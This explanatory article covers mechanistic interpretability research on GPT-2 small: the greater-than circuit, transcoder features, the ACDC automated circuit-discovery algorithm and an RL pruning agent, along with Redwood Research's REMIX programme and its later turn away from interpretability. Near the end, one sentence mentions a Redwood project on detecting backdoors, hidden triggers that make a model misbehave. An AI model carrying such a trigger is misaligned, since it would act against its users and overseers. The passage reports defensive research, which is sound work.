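Hanna and colleagues point out that a circuit that works on several kinds of prompt could still be a lookup table with no arithmetic, in which the heads pass "32" to the MLPs and the MLPs promote a memorised list of the numbers that come after it. They could not rule this out, and concluded that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The mechanism can recognise many situations that call for a larger number and pick out the number to exceed, but the same model fails at "smaller than".

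The model represents start years in numerical order, but there is little evidence that it depends on this order. When the researchers reduced the MLPs' inputs to the two directions in which they varied most, the 97 start years lay in order along a curve. The outputs of the relevant heads had the same layout, while an irrelevant head's did not. This layout could make comparison easy, so it seemed to suggest that the model does arithmetic. But removing those two directions hardly affected performance. Even after the researchers erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference was 64.7%, compared with 81.7% before.

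Transcoders, a newer tool, have allowed a closer look at the MLPs. A transcoder stands in for an MLP but has many more units, called features. It is trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few features active at a time, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used one on MLP 10 and confirmed that this MLP matters for the task and gets the start year through head 9.1.

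A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. These features become active for start years in a certain range and raise the model's output for the years that follow. They never reached the original model's performance, and one feature that raised the output for all years about equally did enough harm that Dunefsky and colleagues also reported results without it.

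Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer's MLP but helps to reproduce the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, so a single feature can represent work that the model spreads over several layers. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. Its researchers found the features with the most influence on the model's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year to see how those features responded.

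The most influential group of features promoted large numbers, consistent with the original study, and many of these features were in the later layers. In ordinary text, one of the features was also active before large prices, percentages and measurements, which fits the circuit's success on the price prompts.

Other features had no clear counterpart in the earlier work. One raises even numbers and lowers odd ones when the start year is odd. It is also active at the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Another raises multiples of five. A third mostly responds to years ending in 1 by raising numbers that end in 2.

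The greater-than features were less clean than the neurons Hanna and colleagues had described. One of the strongest favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Others were extremely narrow, with one active only for start years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. Goodfire says such features look more like special-case lookups.

This only weakly supports the memory explanation. The researchers chose the features from a single prompt, whose start year was 11, and described a hand-picked selection of them. Training a substitute to keep few features active may also encourage it to split a general rule into special cases. In ordinary text, the feature that seemed specific to 11 was active before many different numbers below 30.

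## Automated circuit discovery, lesser-known projects and Redwood's change of mind

The slowest part of tracing a circuit by hand is repeatedly patching a connection, checking whether the prediction changes, and moving a step further back. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), that automates these steps. The paper's first author, Arthur Conmy, had also worked on the IOI paper. Conmy and colleagues write that the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and they thank Oliver Hayman, who worked on an earlier prototype during the programme.

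### How ACDC searches

The user still makes the choices that REMIX participants had to make: a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, matching "corrupted" prompts that don't, and the parts into which to divide the model. Dividing GPT-2 small into heads and MLPs, with separate inputs for each head's query, key and value, gives about 32,000 connections. The user also sets a threshold, τ. ACDC then works as follows:

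1. Treat the whole model as the circuit, and begin at the output.
2. Take one connection leading into the current part, and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Connections deleted earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Measure how much further this moves the circuit's predictions from the full model's. If the change is smaller than τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
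4. After trying every connection into that part, go back to the next part that is still connected, and continue until the input.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives each possible next token y the probability p(y), and the circuit gives it q(y), then

KL = sum over all y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the full model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2. After some deletions, the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, for a divergence of about 0.09. Corrupting one more connection would change the circuit's predictions to 0.5 each and raise the divergence to about 0.19. That increase of about 0.10 is larger than the τ of 0.0575 used in one IOI run, so the connection would stay at that setting.

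ACDC measures how much damage removing each connection adds to a circuit that has already lost others, so the order of removal can matter. If either of two connections would be enough, ACDC can delete the first one it tries without doing damage, but then has to keep the other. This can be a problem in a model with backup heads. The researchers found that the order changed their results on one task, induction.

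The program returns a list of connections. Somebody still has to work out what the parts compute.

### How well it recovered the known circuits

For IOI, the researchers used 50 prompts from a single template and the same kind of three-name replacement prompts as Wang and colleagues. The run took eight minutes on one graphics processor and kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit. Together, the nine heads were sufficient for the task. The paper is inconsistent about which groups they came from, since one passage includes previous token heads among the nine and another lists those heads as missing.

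ACDC missed the negative name movers. When the researchers lowered the threshold to about 0.004, it kept 443 connections and found them, but it also kept many heads that the IOI paper had not identified. When they set it to preserve the logit difference instead of the full model's predictions, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because deleting a negative head counts as an improvement by that measure.

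On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. These included all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. But ACDC recovered only about a quarter of that circuit, which has 262 connections in the version Conmy and colleagues used for comparison. This may not be a failure, since Shi and colleagues found many of the circuit's connections to be unnecessary.

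These results are for chosen thresholds. To judge ACDC more generally, the researchers varied the threshold and scored how well it separated the connections in the hand-made circuit from all the others. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing normally scores about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own measure, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
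| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

With the settings in the first column, ACDC beat two older pruning methods on all three tasks. Its results in the other columns are less reassuring. ACDC found the 68 greater-than connections using the task's own measure, the probability difference, but with that measure it scored only 0.461 across thresholds. A good result from one run can therefore depend heavily on the threshold.

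The best way of replacing values also varied by task. The researchers tested ACDC on two tiny models built to carry out known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros. It scored 0.679 and 0.200 when it used values from other inputs, which had worked better for the language tasks.

### The docstring circuit as a comparison

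The docstring task came from outside REMIX. Stefan Heimersheim, who also co-wrote the ACDC paper, and Jett Janiak found its circuit that same winter in SERI MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers. The circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's docstring. Like IOI and greater-than, the task is clearly defined and code can generate its prompts, so REMIX was not the only programme producing studies of this type.

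Heimersheim and Janiak suggested 37 connections but had no software for testing them one by one. ACDC could do this, and at one threshold it produced a very similar circuit with 34 connections. This circuit omitted two heads that turned out not to matter on these prompts. It also included head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added to their circuit to improve its performance, although they did not know where it belonged.

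Despite this agreement, neither the hand-made circuit nor ACDC's could do the task. The full model favoured the right name by an average logit difference of 0.48. The hand-made circuit scored −1.6 and ACDC's scored −1.7, so both favoured wrong names on average. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 connections scored 0.58. Agreement between a person and the algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that either has found enough of the mechanism.

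Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-traced circuits they compare ACDC against are unreliable. These circuits probably include connections that don't matter and miss some that do, so when ACDC's result differs from one, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong.

### Training an agent to do the search

ACDC searches for each circuit from scratch, so finding one does not make the next easier to find. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours. The training set contained four variants each of IOI, greater-than and the docstring task.

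A cheaper method first estimates how much each connection matters and passes the top 3,000 to the agent. At each step the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove everything that leaves one component, or stop. It cannot restore anything. After each cut, the program measures the circuit's faithfulness,

f = 1 − KL / KL(empty),

where KL(empty) is the divergence with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The agent's reward is the change in

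w × (1 − k / 3,000) − λ × max(0, target − f),

where k is the number of connections left, and w and λ are fixed weights. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka then froze the agent and tested it on seven behaviours it had not trained on. They included acronyms and subject-verb agreement. Both had been on Redwood's 2022 list of suggestions, and other researchers had since published circuits for them. The agent's circuits contained 7 of the 8 components in the published circuit for acronyms and 11 of the 12 in the one for subject-verb agreement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of the agent's circuits had nearly 500 connections in a graph of only 158 components. Random circuits of the same size were useless, which is a better sign.

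Some of what the agent learned seems to carry over. After a little extra training on a new behaviour, it returned smaller circuits than an agent that had trained only on that behaviour, for more than twice as long. The second agent's circuits were typically about 1.65 times as large.

ACDC nonetheless found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison, including these five:

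| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: model runs | Agent: connections | Agent: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 440 | 2,539 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 445 | 2,427 |

All these circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.9, except the agent's docstring circuit, which reached 0.89. The agent's figures in the last two rows leave out the extra training, which took about 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC needed for any of them. The original training took about 600,000 runs. Even without extra training, the agent would have to handle roughly a hundred new behaviours before it saved any computation, and its circuits would be larger. Khadka claims only that a model can learn the search and reuse it, not that this saves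 computation overall.

The agent also depends on the first ranking to include the right connections among the 3,000 candidates. Khadka left out induction, one of REMIX's teaching examples, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed about 16,000 candidates. So the method has been tried mainly on compact circuits, which are also the kind people had managed to find by hand.

### Memorisation in GPT-2 small

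At REMIX, Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain studied memorisation in GPT-2 small, whereas the training material had recommended behaviours that a simple algorithm can explain. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was advising REMIX teams, published a recording of a conversation with them as *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*. In the accompanying note, he reports no findings and describes the recording as an experiment to see whether other people would benefit from hearing feedback on someone else's project.

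### The dispute over mentorship

In spring 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood that discussed REMIX. They wrote that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its interpretability methods, and that many of the projects failed, predictably and avoidably, for lack of adequate mentorship. They also wrote that Redwood did not intend to pursue this research for more than another six months, and they doubted that the programme could be justified even on optimistic assumptions. They estimated that as much as 25 to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone on expanding projects such as REMIX before it had a research agenda it was confident in.

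The charge about mentorship is hard to assess. The critics relied on private conversations and did not name the failed projects or say how many there were. Their range of 30 to 50 people matches the one in Redwood's announcement, so it may not be a count of those who attended. Nanda, an experienced researcher, advised some teams on calls, but it is unclear how much advice they got. Some month-long projects by newcomers would probably have failed even with excellent supervision.

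Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied publicly and conceded a good deal but did not mention REMIX by name. Thomas thought Redwood's most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly, which had strained its inexperienced managers. Two people at Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had warned about this several times. Thomas had worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute. Thomas also disagreed with the critics about which work mattered most and ranked causal scrubbing well above the IOI paper.

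Other replies were more favourable. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the IOI paper, objected that the critics' standard would make any ambitious research programme look bad, since almost any failure seems obvious afterwards. Steinhardt was defending an earlier Redwood project, but the point also applies to the word "predictable" here. Another commenter noted that senior researchers were among the field's scarcest resources, which made the demand for more of them hard to meet.

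A member of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said Redwood's training programmes and recruitment were the group's largest source of staff. Three employees and two people on work trials had come through Redwood. The commenter had close social ties to Redwood and did not separate REMIX from Redwood's other programmes. Still, a participant whose project failed could have learned enough to be hired elsewhere.

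### Why Redwood moved away from interpretability

The organisers have since confirmed that they were losing faith in the research while teaching it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Redwood researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt place the change in late 2022. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom during REMIX's week-long holiday in about December, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He became steadily more sceptical. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

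These are memories from years later, but they agree with the reservations Shlegeris published in the announcement. They weaken one of REMIX's attractions for participants, the possibility of continuing the same research in a job at Redwood. But they don't show that running REMIX was a mistake, since some of Redwood's reasons for it, such as training people, did not depend on the research.

Causal scrubbing itself was part of the reason. It gave Redwood's researchers a way to score explanations numerically, and when they applied it to explanations that people had proposed over the years, most of the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt felt that the literature had led them to expect much better. Some papers had specific flaws, and others gave the impression that researchers understood more than they did, although Greenblatt acknowledges that Redwood may not have read them carefully enough.

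Greenblatt's unpublished work on how models predict "is" and "was" suggested the same conclusion. Greenblatt split the predictions of models with two to four layers into the effects of individual words, then of pairs of words, and so on. There were many small effects, including extra weight on a capitalised word and corrections that partly undid other effects. Greenblatt found no simple way to write them all down, or to reproduce the model's statistics without training another model.

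Greenblatt took this as a warning about experiments that intervene on a model. If changing a part of the model changes its answer, that part is one of the mechanisms behind the answer, but it may not be the main one, and there may be a long tail of others. A researcher who doesn't ask what fraction of the effect a mechanism explains can easily mistake part of the explanation for the whole. GPT-2 small's errors, which the IOI circuit reproduces poorly, are a good example of what a partial explanation can miss. However, Greenblatt's evidence came from very small models and might not carry over entirely to larger ones.

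The other doubt was whether detailed explanations of models were useful. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered particular safety problems, they very often found an easier solution that did not require one. In 2023 Redwood turned to problems where access to a model's internals might offer a clear advantage over studying its behaviour. Even there, in a project on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), simple methods did better than more sophisticated ones inspired partly by causal scrubbing.

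Shlegeris now thinks the right choice for Redwood in that period was to "not do interpretability, basically," and to spend more time on how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would need. He believes interpretability is still worth doing, but for reasons other than the original ones. Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that mechanistic interpretability will solve most safety problems, but finds it reasonable to pick out good individual projects, as Nanda does with junior researchers.

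Shlegeris had encouraged the IOI team to find the biggest circuit yet, and still thinks the result helped the field, at least by showing that models are less tidy than researchers would like. If Redwood was going to do interpretability at all, Shlegeris would have preferred it to work like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting, testing simple hypotheses in straightforward ways, and reporting the results, without requiring each project to follow from a plan for making AI safe.
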